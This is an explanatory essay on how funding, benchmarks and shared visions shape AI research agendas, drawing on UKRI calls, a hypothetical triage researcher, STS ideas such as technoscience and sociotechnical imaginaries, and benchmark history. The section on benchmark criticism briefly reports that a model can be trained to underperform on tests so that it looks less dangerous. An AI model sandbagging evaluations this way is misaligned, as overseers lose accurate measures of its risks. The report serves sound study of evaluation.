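# How shared visions of AI shape which research problems get funded and pursued

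## How AI research problems get chosen and paid for

Artificial intelligence (AI) research builds computer systems that do things for which people need intelligence, and studies how those systems behave. The field has always had more possible problems than people and money to work on them. A laboratory could spend the next five years making its language model (a program that produces text by prediction) larger, getting it to explain its outputs, or studying what happens when a hospital ward starts using it. Which of these it does depends on a long series of decisions by funders, reviewers, managers and researchers. The problems they currently treat as worth working on make up the field's research agenda.

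A rivalry between two ways of building AI has shaped many of those decisions. In symbolic AI, programmers write knowledge down as explicit rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis", and the program reasons by applying them. A neural network is instead a large set of numerical connections, and training adjusts the numbers, example by example, until the outputs are right. Both approaches are about as old as the field, which took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Frank Rosenblatt presented an early neural network, the perceptron, in 1958, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a damaging analysis of it in 1969. Symbolic AI also had setbacks, including a harsh British report by James Lighthill in 1973 and the disappointments that followed Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which began in 1982. Neural networks revived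 in the later 1980s and have dominated since 2012, when one won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

### Who pays

Companies are by far the largest funders. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. Companies spend that money on sales staff and data centres as well as research, so the figure is not a research budget, but its scale still matters. When the AI developer Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

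Governments spend smaller sums. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together Britain's public research councils, has committed a record £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, and AI is its biggest investment area for those years. In China, public and private money are hard to separate. Private investors there put in $12.4 billion in 2025, Quartz reported from the Stanford survey, but state-backed investment funds have channelled an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000.

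Armed forces pay for AI largely through contracts. By Stanford HAI's count, US federal agencies committed $810 million to AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024, of which the Department of Defense accounted for about $600 million (74%). The department accounted for only about 2% of AI grants, through which most university researchers receive public money.

Charitable foundations also fund AI research, notably on AI safety and the social effects of AI, but their total spending is hard to establish because it is spread over many private grants. Publications are easier to count, and nonprofit organisations of all kinds produced 4.6% of those on AI in 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

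### The route of one proposal

A hypothetical computer scientist at a British university needs a grant. She wants to build a hospital triage program that learns rules a nurse can read, and to spend a year on the wards finding out what nurses accept as an explanation.

Before she looks at any particular competition, she encounters UKRI's definition of AI. On *Artificial intelligence technologies*, a web page that describes what it supports under that name, UKRI defines these technologies as aiming to reproduce or surpass abilities "that would require intelligence if humans were to perform them". It lists learning and adaptation, sensory understanding, reasoning and planning, search and optimisation, autonomy, and creativity. Her rule-learning program fits easily under reasoning, but her year on the wards doesn't reproduce anyone's abilities. UKRI does not forbid the ward work, and on the same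 page it asks for work with the humanities and social sciences and calls AI's impact on society a critically important subject. But the area "primarily" covers fundamental advances in the technology, and applications belong to other subject areas. The definition therefore makes the program the core of her plan and the ward work an extra.

Such wording can also last for years. UKRI last updated the page in April 2026, but much of its case for the area still rests on an industrial strategy and a government AI deal from 2017 and 2018.

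In August 2026, a real call that suits her appears. UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* funds work on "explainable AI", meaning systems whose workings and outputs people can understand. A project can cost up to £602,500 over at most 24 months, and UKRI pays 80% of the cost. UKRI lists the total fund as £12.05 million, which equals the maximum cost of twenty projects.

Some of the text suits her project. UKRI wants speculative work, says projects need not achieve all their goals, and lists systems that are interpretable by design among several active areas. But it will not fund applications in which most of the research is non-technical, "such as purely social science, legal, policy or ethical studies". It also asks every applicant to explain how success could serve the ambitions in the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and Industrial Strategy. To meet these conditions,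 she cuts the year on the wards to six weeks and adds a paragraph about hospital productivity.

She cut the ten and a half months herself, before any reviewer had turned anything down, so they won't appear in any count of rejected proposals. This step may well be the largest one, and anyone who studies funding by looking only at which proposals won or lost will miss it.

Usually, outside experts review the proposals and a panel ranks them. For this call, UKRI is trying distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. Each proposal receives up to eight reviews, which determine the ranking. There is no panel, and applicants cannot respond to the reviews. An algorithm assigns the proposals so that applicants cannot improve their own position by marking down a rival. However, every reviewer has read the same call and decided to bid for it, so if most bidders work on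 neural networks, most reviewers will too. UKRI makes the final decision and reserves the right to balance the set of winners, so an unusual project could still be funded on those grounds.

If she wins the grant, she will need computing power, which researchers call compute. The grant can cover compute costs but no single piece of equipment worth more than £25,000, so she cannot buy a powerful machine. She can apply separately for time on a public one. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that handles AI, advertises awards of 10,000 hours on graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train neural networks. That is enough to run a hundred chips for about four days. Her rule-learning method may not need such chips, in which case the award would be much less useful to her than to a colleague who trains neural networks.

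Universities rarely compete with companies in building leading AI models. Of the 95 notable models that the research group Epoch AI identified for 2025, companies alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one, according to figures reprinted by Stanford HAI. Epoch judges which models are notable, using criteria such as record performance and citations. UKRI concludes that British academics "should not try to imitate industry" and should look for problems that companies have missed or cannot yet make money from.

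Publication is the last point at which a research project can stall. Universities still wrote 68% of AI publications in 2024. Machine learning has far more publications and a much larger conference audience than symbolic AI. Stanford HAI classified about 196,000 publications from that year as "machine learning", against about 20,600 as knowledge-based systems and 11,500 as logic and reasoning, the two labels closest to symbolic AI. (One paper can carry several labels.) NeurIPS, the biggest machine-learning conference, drew some 26,000 people in 2025, compared with about 180 at KR, the specialist meeting on knowledge representation.

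She can therefore write for a small audience that knows her methods or a much larger one that mostly does not. The larger audience will probably want a benchmark result, which is a score on a fixed task with a shared dataset. Such scores exist for triage accuracy, but there is none that reviewers would recognise for whether a tired nurse on a night shift can follow the program's reasons. If her program is two points less accurate than a neural network, her paper is at risk of rejection, and so is her next grant application, because the publications from one grant are the track record for the next.

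### Three ordinary explanations

Why would a funder choose explainable AI over the many other things it could buy? Three answers come to mind before any theory does.

UKRI makes an economic case for explainable AI, arguing that worries about transparency, safety and bias have begun to hold back the use of AI and that better explanations could open new markets for British firms. Companies also invest for expected returns, with far more money, though those returns are often far off. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion as well. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to accounting, because the company's rising value forced it to restate what it owed on certain notes, and reads the underlying business as profitable. Even so, its compute commitments of $800 billion are about fifty times that revenue, and because they run over years, they are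 based on expected future sales.

Researchers choose problems that will win grants, which they need to keep their posts and hire staff, and some also choose out of curiosity. Ambitious researchers also change employers and take their problems with them. UKRI worries that universities are losing AI staff to companies because they cannot match the companies' salaries, computing resources or large datasets.

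A problem may also get funded because the evidence makes it look the most promising. Neural networks have beaten hand-written rules on task after task, so people now use them, and it makes sense to pay for research into why they behave as they do. This explanation is the hardest to rule out, since methods quite often get funded because they work. Its weakness is that evidence about what works comes from research that somebody has already paid for, so there will be little evidence for a method that nobody has funded for twenty years.

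### What science and technology studies adds

Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people make science and technology, and how both shape and are shaped by social arrangements. It formed from the 1960s onwards out of history, philosophy, sociology and related fields. STS scholars can accept that money, ambition and evidence matter, but they ask where the underlying assumptions come from, such as why some effects count as benefits and others as drawbacks, or why a benchmark score counts as evidence when a nurse's opinion does not.

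One of their main tools is the idea of co-production. In the opening chapter of *States of Knowledge*, a book she edited, the Harvard STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff (2004) argues that the ways in which people know and represent the world are inseparable from the ways in which they choose to live in it. Her example, from a chapter by Clark Miller, is the climate. People used to think of climate as a collection of local weather patterns. Once they saw it as a single global system, governments had a reason to create global institutions to deal with it, and those institutions could claim both scientific and political authority. The new knowledge and the new politics developed together, and it makes little sense to call either one simply the cause of the other.

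In Future Earth's interview *To be inclusive, you need more voices* (2014), Jasanoff distinguishes weak from strong co-production. In the weak version, people meet to produce knowledge that they will later trust because they helped make it. In the strong version, they also build a picture of the world as they want it to be. UKRI's definition of AI is plausibly an example of the strong version, because it describes a field and, with a budget behind it, helps create that field.

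Jasanoff calls co-production an idiom, a way of interpreting complicated events, and says scholars should not present it as a theory with laws and predictions. Researchers therefore cannot test it against the profit motive as a rival explanation. They can use it to decide what to examine, but any claim that evidence could disprove has to be narrower than co-production itself.

*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) defines undone science as research that social movements or civic groups want but that stays unfunded, incomplete or ignored. In one case, people living beside oil refineries and chemical plants in Louisiana and California suspected that the fumes were making them ill, but little research existed to tell them whether they were right. They took their own air samples with cheap devices called buckets, which catch a few minutes of air, typically when a plant is flaring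 or has had an accident. In 2001 activists announced that a sample taken near a refinery in New Sarpy, Louisiana, contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene. Officials rejected such comparisons because the state's limits apply to averages over eight hours or a year. Shell began an extensive monitoring programme in the nearby town of Norco, but designed it around long-term averages. The residents wanted to know whether short peaks harm people, and that remained unstudied.

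David Hess, one of the co-authors, later called undone science "a structured absence", as quoted in Science for the People's *Science as Social Struggle*. He meant that such gaps follow from unequal power over what funders treat as important. That is a strong claim to rest on a few cases, and Frickel and colleagues say they cannot settle how far it holds across other fields. Calling research "undone" marks a disagreement over what to fund, but does not show that a funder chose badly. Every budget leaves most things undone, and what a movement sees as a gap may look to a research council like a poor use of money. The ten and a half months that our computer scientist deleted would count as undone science if a nurses' union had been asking for that year on the wards.

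Shared visions of the future might also quietly steer research. UKRI's AI strategy opens with a vision of a Britain that "develops and fully harnesses the power of AI" for growth and better lives, and UKRI tells applicants for explainable-AI funding that the country should become an "AI maker rather than AI taker". Without this vision, officials might have drawn the boundary of AI differently, counted different things as a return, or never opened the competition. A sceptic could reply that profit, ambition and evidence are enough to explain the funding. Ministers want growth, researchers want grants and neural networks work, so the same twenty projects would have been funded anyway. How could anyone tell whether shared visions add anything to these three explanations?

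## Technoscience: research judged by what it can make happen

The hardest of the three ordinary explanations to rule out was that funders back methods that work. But "work" means different things in different fields. A physicist who says a theory works means that its predictions came true, while an AI researcher who says a method works usually means that a system did something, such as transcribing a phone call with fewer mistakes than the last system. STS scholars call this second kind of research technoscience. It matters for funding because people who judge research by what it can make happen will tend to pick problems that can produce visible results.

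### One word, two claims

The philosopher Gilbert Hottois introduced the word "technoscience" in the 1970s. His encyclopedia article *Technoscience* traces its first important use to his 1978 essay on ethics. Hottois was objecting to philosophers who saw science as a body of theory and technology as something that came afterwards. One of his examples is genetics, where working out what a gene does is already part of learning to make a medicine from it.

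Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, helped to popularize the word "technoscience" with *Science in Action* (1987). He used the plural, "technosciences", for the sciences as people make them in practice, through conflicts and alliances that involve institutions, machines and laboratory animals. He considered pure science a myth. The American scholar Donna Haraway broadened the term further in a 1997 book whose title includes OncoMouse, a patented laboratory mouse that carries added genes for the study of cancer. As Hottois tells it, Haraway's technoscience could include everything from symbols to the physical processes of nature.

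In this broad sense, "technoscience" implies that no science can be separated from technology and society. That may well be true, but it doesn't help explain what is distinctive about AI, because it applies equally to every other science.

A group of philosophers around Alfred Nordmann makes a narrower claim. In *Matters of Interest*, Bensaude-Vincent, Loeve and colleagues (2011) use the term "purification" for a task experimenters have traditionally had to do, separating what nature did from what they did themselves. With a barometer this is easy enough: "we make the vacuum, nature makes the column of mercury fall", as the same group puts it elsewhere. The group defines research as science insofar as the researchers aim at purification, and as technoscience where they give it up.

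Researchers might stop trying to separate what is natural from what they have made, either because it is impossible or because they see no point in it. It is unclear, for example, what would count as the "natural" behaviour of a genetically engineered animal. Chemists who grow carbon nanotubes (minute cylinders of carbon) want to make an artefact, so they have no reason to ask how much of it is natural, whereas physicists looking for the Higgs boson have to be sure that their apparatus did not produce the signal.

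Carbon has been both kinds of object. Dmitri Mendeleev, who published his periodic table in 1869, treated it as an element, an abstract entity whose place in a general order helped chemists predict elements that nobody had yet isolated. In recent decades researchers have been more interested in what they can make from it, such as reinforcing fibres, semiconductors and graphene, a sheet one atom thick.

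Some philosophers object that technology cannot distinguish a separate kind of research, because science has always depended on instruments. Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues agree that science has always depended on instruments, but argue that technology can still make this distinction. A scientist may need a great deal of control over an experiment, but uses it to find out whether a statement is true, whereas in technoscience the control is itself the result.

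The group's primer, *Science vs. Technoscience* (Nordmann, Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues, 2011), sets out the contrast in a long table, of which these are the rows that matter most for AI:

| | Science | Technoscience |
|---|---|---|
| Typical paper | "We tested a hypothesis" | "We have produced this phenomenon" |
| What counts as knowledge | A statement that evidence can support or undermine | A demonstrated ability to produce or control something |
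| Use of theory | Researchers test it | Researchers build models with it |
| Guiding ideal | The search for truth | Innovation |

Technoscience in this sense differs from engineering in what counts as success. A technoscientific researcher succeeds by showing that something is possible, even with a prototype that nobody could use, while an engineer needs the pump or the bridge to work and often relies on old, familiar designs.

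Nordmann and colleagues insist that the two columns are ideal types, the sociologist Max Weber's term for deliberately simplified pictures that help people think about messy cases. The columns are not meant for classifying projects or disciplines. Most researchers have learned both roles, and many projects mix them.

The word "technoscience" has served as an accusation, a description and a compliment, which is reason to suspect that it is only a buzzword. According to Hottois, French critics have blamed technoscience for ills from pollution to globalisation. In British science policy, the word has lately become a compliment. *Technoscience, Metascience and Social Science*, a blog post by a funder at the Economic and Social Research Council, finds policy papers using it for research that spends more on coding, technicians and data curation, and that produces tools and datasets instead of articles.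 The writer wonders how far this differs from what almost every research leader already says they want. The primer's definition is at least specific enough to test on real research, to see whether it distinguishes between cases.

### Trying the definition on AI

In *AI in the age of technoscience*, Weber and Prietl (2021) compare three approaches that have dominated AI: symbolic AI, connectionism (the older name for neural-network research) and today's data-driven AI. Each rests on premises about what knowledge is and what the world is like, and they argue that researchers too often leave these premises unstated. In the case of the triage program, a programmer who writes a rule about meningitis assumes that doctors can state what they know explicitly, while someone who trains a network on old hospital records assumes that the records contain the pattern that matters.

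Weber and Prietl argue that AI programs are not neutral, citing racist risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and sexist recruiting software. These cases show that a system can work as its builders intended and still do harm, but not that the data-driven approach is to blame, since a programmer can also write a prejudice into a rule by hand.

People inside the field describe it similarly. In an analysis of rigour in AI written at Google DeepMind, Nguyen writes that AI has gained extraordinary capabilities largely through "performance-driven iteration", without the theoretical understanding that usually comes before a reliable technology. The AI researcher François Chollet told Koch and Peterson (2024), in an interview for their history of the field, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, that AI researchers build systems and define them by what they can do, so "we're not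 doing science here. We're doing engineering." By the primer's definitions, "engineering" is the wrong word, because a record-breaking system that nobody ever uses is a demonstration, not a product.

AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to identify what was in a photograph. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points below that of any rival, yet it contained almost no new theory. According to Koch and Peterson, its design was nearly identical to that of a network from 1989, and the main novelty was that its makers could train it on graphics chips, which let them go from about 10,000 adjustable numbers to 60 million. The technoscientific claim "We have produced this phenomenon" fits this result very well. The result also tested a narrow hypothesis that could have turned out false, that this network would make fewer mistakes than the others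 on pictures it had never processed.

Scaling laws are harder to classify. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that they could predict a language model's performance from its size, the amount of training data and the computation spent on training. Each tenfold increase in size lowers the model's prediction error by roughly the same percentage, provided that data and computation keep up. This relationship is general, and anyone with enough money can test it by predicting the error of a new model and then training it. But people built all the models that show this pattern, using particular designs and training recipes, so it is difficult to say how much of the pattern comes from language and how much from those choices. The engineered animal posed the same difficulty. Laboratories also use the relationship to estimate what a much larger model will achieve before paying to train it. *Tinkering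 Against Scaling* (2025) describes how people came to see this observed regularity as a law, and scaling as the only way forward.

AI systems can also write mathematical proofs that a separate program, a proof checker, verifies step by step. A theorem proved this way is a clear case of scientific knowledge. It is true regardless of who or what wrote the proof, so purification succeeds completely. An AI laboratory that announces such a proof is usually also reporting that its system can prove theorems of that difficulty. If the proof is so long that nobody learns from it why the theorem holds, mathematicians may be disappointed, but the demonstration of the system's ability is just as impressive.

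Research into how a network arrives at its answers comes closest to ordinary hypothesis-testing. *Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, outlines an example modelled on a real study. Mathematical analysis of one simplified layer of "attention", the mechanism a language model uses to weigh the parts of its input against one another, suggests that a longer input will keep the model closer to the input's main topic. If so, the model's output should resemble the prompt more closely as prompts get longer, and a flat or falling trend would refute the idea. The test takes prompts of 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from 200 private documents and runs them on three openly available language models and, as a control, an older type of network without attention. The control serves as purification because it helps to show whether the effect comes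 from attention or would appear in any network. Although everything under study is man-made, the research is still science in the primer's sense.

Diaz-Rodriguez thinks reviewers would probably reject such a paper, treating its hypothesis test as a disappointing demonstration. They would ask why it did not use the newest models and whether the insight improves anybody's score.

All four cases combine a statement that could be false with a demonstrated capability. The contrast is therefore a poor way to sort results, as the people who proposed it said it would be. It is more useful for asking which of the two earns a researcher a grant or publication. In AI, that has mostly been the capability, in the form of a benchmark score.

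### What a benchmark measures

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, which defines what a model must predict; a standard dataset, which the organisers split into training and test data; a metric, which scores the model's answers numerically; and a public leaderboard, which ranks the results. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit, from 0 to 9, in a small greyscale image.

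Suppose the test set has n items. For each item, x is the input, y is the right answer and f(x) is the model's answer. The metric, ℓ, gives a penalty for any mismatch, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The model's error is the average penalty:

error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The best current methods get about 99.87% of MNIST right, which comes to 13 mistakes on its 10,000 test images.

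This average is a good estimate of how the model would do on an endless supply of similar items if the test items played no part in building the model, were drawn independently from a single source, and are numerous enough. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough. The estimate covers only items of the same kind, so a claim such as "computers can now read handwriting" needs further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M implies an inference I only together with assumptions A. If a hospital took a triage program's high score to mean that the program was safe on its own wards, it would be assuming, among other things, that its patients resembled those in the dataset.

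### From patient money to the common task

AI researchers showed off capabilities long before they had benchmarks. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The older ones remembered a small community funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. One of them called this funding "patient money". It came without required deliverables or even a statement of work. People presented programs that did something clever on a toy problem, and one interviewee recalled "Oh my God it does that?" as the measure of success.

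Koch and Peterson describe how this patient funding worked. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed the agency's early computing programmes, wanted to fund people rather than projects, and MIT received a $2.2 million grant in 1963. Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as rules), recalled meetings at which twenty or thirty grant-holders discussed science for a few days and helped the agency plan its next year or two of projects. When researchers wrote clumsy paragraphs about the military value of their work, agency staff wrote better ones that the researchers never saw. In this period, grant-holders had a large say in the research agenda.

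The arrangement's weakness was that the agency could not tell which researchers were making progress. Some programme managers lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they watched for confidence or nervousness in the speakers and for reactions on the other grant-holders' faces. Researchers risked nothing by making promises. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in 1966 Seymour Papert and Marvin Minsky assigned a group of MIT students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. Three years later, John Pierce of Bell Labs compared speech recognition's appeal to investors with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

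In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, had a small budget for speech recognition and needed to show what it bought. He proposed a contest in which every team would work on the same task and the agency would score their programs on recordings that none of the programs had processed before. The team that transcribed the most words correctly would get the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. This became the common task method, or common task framework. Bill Highleyman, who wrote a thesis on recognising handwritten characters in 1959, had anticipated the idea by sending his dataset to other researchers by post, but DARPA had the money to make people take part.

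Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a program built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers the most likely sequence of words from the sounds. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly, to general surprise. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical model won decisively.

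Contests then spread beyond the agency's control. Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) describes how a graduate student, David Aha, set up a public repository of datasets that let anyone with a computer train a model and compare results. In 1993, language researchers got a large shared dataset, the Penn Treebank. Many of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees said benchmarks became dominant in the late 1990s and early 2000s. One credited Anthony Tether, who became director of DARPA in 2001, and summed up his policy as "show me the metrics". That is well over a decade after Sears, but the two accounts are compatible because speech researchers had benchmarks first and the demand for yearly scores came later.

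### The case that benchmarks narrowed the field

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking helped turn AI into an epistemic monoculture, a field that accepts one way of showing progress and neglects the others. They rely on 45 interviews, archives and a count of about 90,000 papers.

The argument starts from the disorder of early AI. John McCarthy thought that machines should reason by formal logic, Minsky that intelligence would arise from many limited modules acting together, and Frank Rosenblatt that it needed something like neurons. They had no shared test because they disagreed about what a good theory of intelligence should do. "If he wins it will be nice, but he can't," Minsky said of McCarthy's programme. The evidence for this premise is good because it comes from the rivals themselves.

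Benchmarking ended the deadlock by ranking predictive accuracy above all other values and letting the funder choose the tasks. Everyone knew that counting correct words was crude, since it ignored how much each word mattered to the meaning of a sentence. But it settled the choice between two approaches after years of debate had failed to.

For roughly 25 years, though, the field used benchmarks and still pursued a variety of methods. Editors and theorists cared about more than benchmark scores. Papers often included learning curves, which plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that needed little data could look good. One influential theory favoured simple models, and another favoured methods that used little computation. Computers were also too slow for any approach to get far ahead, and several were popular in turn. Benchmarking alone therefore cannot have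 produced the monoculture, and Koch and Peterson do not claim that it did.

In their account, researchers after 2012 could make neural networks more accurate simply by adding chips and data, which other methods could not exploit to the same extent. But larger networks were harder to explain and used more data and electricity. At a 2017 conference, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared the new style of research to alchemy. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, replied furiously that rejecting methods that work because nobody yet has a theory of them is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. LeCun was defending technoscience as a policy, and the later record of neural networks favors his position.

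When reviewers want a record score, the safest plan for researchers is to improve the current best system slightly. Company managers reason the same way. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the path of least resistance, because some improvement is guaranteed, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. Other approaches then lose recruits, stop improving and look even worse in the next comparison. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a reworked version of the argument, calls the relation between benchmarks and neural networks a symbiosis. Researchers found it increasingly hard to judge opaque networks by anything except scores, so they relied on scores even more.

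Publications on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while those on other methods stayed level until the data end in 2018. Koch and Peterson treat a level count in a growing field as decline. That is reasonable as a measure of share, but researchers were still producing about as much work on the older methods as before. The papers come from fourteen leading conferences, so the count would miss work that moved to specialist meetings.

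A more serious difficulty is that the same curve would appear if neural networks were simply better and researchers had noticed. Separating the two explanations would require cases in which a method scored lower and lost its funding even though it did something else users wanted, such as explaining its decisions. Koch and Peterson show that explainable methods fell behind, but they do not measure how much anyone wanted them. They also grant that AI made its most dramatic progress after the field gave up its autonomy, and largely because it did. They think the question of whether monocultures are better or worse for knowledge cannot be answered.

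### Who can win a benchmark

Defenders of benchmarks can reply, with strong historical support, that scores let outsiders beat the establishment, as the hidden Markov model did in 1987 and neural networks did in 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma" around neural networks. He thinks that without ImageNet the community might have taken many more years to accept them, or might never have accepted them. In 2011, a panel of eminent reviewers would probably not have committed the field's funding to them.

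Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* defends benchmarks on different grounds. Statisticians advised locking test data in a vault, since people who can try repeatedly will end up fitting their models to the test. Machine-learning researchers put the data on the internet instead, and Hardt writes of benchmarks, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed remember the outsiders' story differently. They blamed the retreat of neural networks before 2011 on funders who would not pay for ideas that did badly in evaluations at first. Both accounts can be accurate. Researchers can use a benchmark to prove the worth of an unpopular method once it performs well, but until then they need funding that doesn't depend on benchmark results.

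Benchmarks let outsiders win with an unusual method, as long as they have the same aim as everyone else. Rosenblatt's successors wanted to recognise images, as their rivals did, and could prove their point on the rivals' own test. The computer scientist who wants nurses to be able to follow her program's reasons cannot do this, because she is not trying to improve accuracy at triage. She could build a benchmark for explanations, but she would first have to persuade other people to care about it.

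The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether the change was an improvement. Some regretted the loss of the field's earlier willingness to take risks. Others said that comparing results had brought people together and had moved the field away from methods that people liked for their elegance but that performed poorly. Nearly all, including many who considered benchmarks necessary, found the current ones increasingly insufficient. One complained that a typical paper must aim "to get another 2%" and the bold type that marks the best result in a table.

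They also described a cycle, which suggests that the "monoculture" may not be permanent. After a breakthrough, researchers apply the new method as widely as they can. Once the easy results run out, they turn to its flaws and look for alternatives, until the next breakthrough. Several thought that the current round had concentrated the field more than earlier ones, and one said that peers from linguistics had left because they felt alienated by the focus on machine learning. The study interviewed only 26 people, some of whom were recommended by others in the group, so it cannot show how common any of these opinions is. The interviews also took place from November 2022 to May 2023, just as ChatGPT was upending the field.

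### Better tests and the choice of tasks

Criticism of benchmarks has become a research area. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and grouped the problems under nine headings. Some problems are technical, such as wrong labels or test questions that have leaked into the training data. Others concern incentives. Developers can deliberately train a model to underperform, for instance to make it look less dangerous, and some tests presented as measures of safety largely measure general ability. Because the review selected papers that criticised benchmarks, it can't show what share of benchmarks is sound. As the review explains, the question has become urgent because benchmarks will help to determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risks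 under the European Union's AI Act.

Freiesleben and Zezulka are more hopeful. They think a score can support substantial conclusions if researchers state and check the assumptions that link the two. To conclude from ImageNet scores that "we are getting better at image classification", researchers need evidence that the gains carry over to other collections of images and that ImageNet's categories fairly represent the general task. Their other case is a contest in which sociologists asked teams to predict how young people's lives would turn out. Every model did badly, and some researchers wondered whether such outcomes are unpredictable in principle. They may be, but researchers would first have to rule out that the sample was too small or that the data left out something important. Here a prediction contest is used as evidence about the world, which is a further reason not to treat science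 and technoscience as separate categories.

Diaz-Rodriguez wants reviewers to be willing to accept papers that state an idea, predict a pattern it should produce in real models and test for that pattern, even without a record score or a vast computing budget. Diaz-Rodriguez's paper also sets out the main objections. Researchers can unconsciously tune a small, custom-made experiment until it confirms the explanation they favour, whereas a public benchmark is harder to manipulate. And if poorer laboratories cannot afford large experiments, perhaps funders should give them money and the standards of evidence should stay the same. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that explicit predictions and control experiments can be just as rigorous, and that standards which exclude most researchers also damage knowledge. The first reply is convincing when the prediction is fixed in advance. The second depends on how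 many good ideas the field is losing, which nobody has counted.

None of these reforms would settle which tasks are worth testing. A contest can show which team has built the best speech recogniser, but only after someone has decided they want machines that recognise speech. DARPA chose speech recognition in the 1980s because it saw military and commercial uses for it. Today, companies and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks that the rest of the field uses, according to earlier work by Koch that Koch and Peterson cite.

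## Sociotechnical imaginaries: shared visions that institutions act on

Before DARPA could run a contest for speech recognition, somebody had to want machines that recognised speech and picture how people would use them. Governments, companies and professions hold many such pictures of the future. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" (imaginaries for short) to describe those around which a society organises its scientific and technological projects.

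The noun "imaginary" comes from social theory. Benedict Anderson described the nation as an imagined community because most of its members never meet, and the philosopher Charles Taylor used "social imaginary" for people's everyday sense of how they fit together and what they can expect of one another. Neither gave science and technology much of a role.

### Two definitions

In 2009, Jasanoff and Kim defined imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that are "reflected in the design and fulfillment of" scientific or technological projects specific to a nation. Under this definition, an imaginary belongs to a country, and researchers look for it in that country's projects.

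Jasanoff revised the definition in her introduction to *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), her and Kim's book of case studies. She defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on shared ideas of social life and social order, which people believe to be "attainable through, and supportive of, advances in science and technology".

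Sheila Jasanoff later broadened the definition beyond nations, so a company, a social movement or a profession can also have an imaginary. She also required that the holders want the future they imagine, and she stated the conditions about institutions and public performance that the 2009 version had left implicit in its focus on national projects.

### What would count as evidence

Jasanoff gives no test for each part of the definition, but it isn't hard to work out what one would look like.

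A vision is collectively held if people who don't work for its promoters also reason from it. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, the research proposal from which the concept grew, gives an example from South Korea. In 2005 it emerged that the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-Suk had fabricated celebrated results on human stem cells. In one poll taken afterward, nearly 70% of South Koreans still wanted his team to have a second chance if it possessed the "indigenous technology". If only a ministry's press office had talked that way, the vision would not count as collectively held. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* adds that a single person's vision doesn't qualify until others adopt it and start working to make it real.

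Institutions stabilise a vision when they write it into laws, budgets and agencies that outlast the people who thought of it. South Korea's president Park Chung Hee even put his into the constitution, which from 1972 called for developing science and technology to serve the economy.

A vision is "publicly performed" when people act it out before an audience, in speeches, exhibitions, demonstrations or ceremonies. South Korea's first president, Syngman Rhee, spoke at an Atoms for Peace exhibition in Seoul in 1956. A physicist in the country's nuclear programme remembered Rhee asking him in 1957 whether South Korea could build atomic bombs. Only the exhibition counts as a public performance, because Rhee asked his question in private.

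The future must also be desirable to the people who hold the vision, though not necessarily to anyone else. One chapter of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* traces how the colonial politician Cecil Rhodes's personal vision, built on mining, agriculture and racial separation, grew into a collective one that gave a racist state its infrastructure. A forecast that AI will put clerks out of work isn't an imaginary unless somebody wants that future, so a researcher checking for desirability would ask who expects to benefit.

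Finally, the imagined society must be achieved through science and technology and must support further advances in them. A campaign to introduce a four-day week through legislation doesn't meet this condition. A government's vision would meet it if the government expected AI to shorten the working week and wanted a better-educated population to use its free time to invent more AI.

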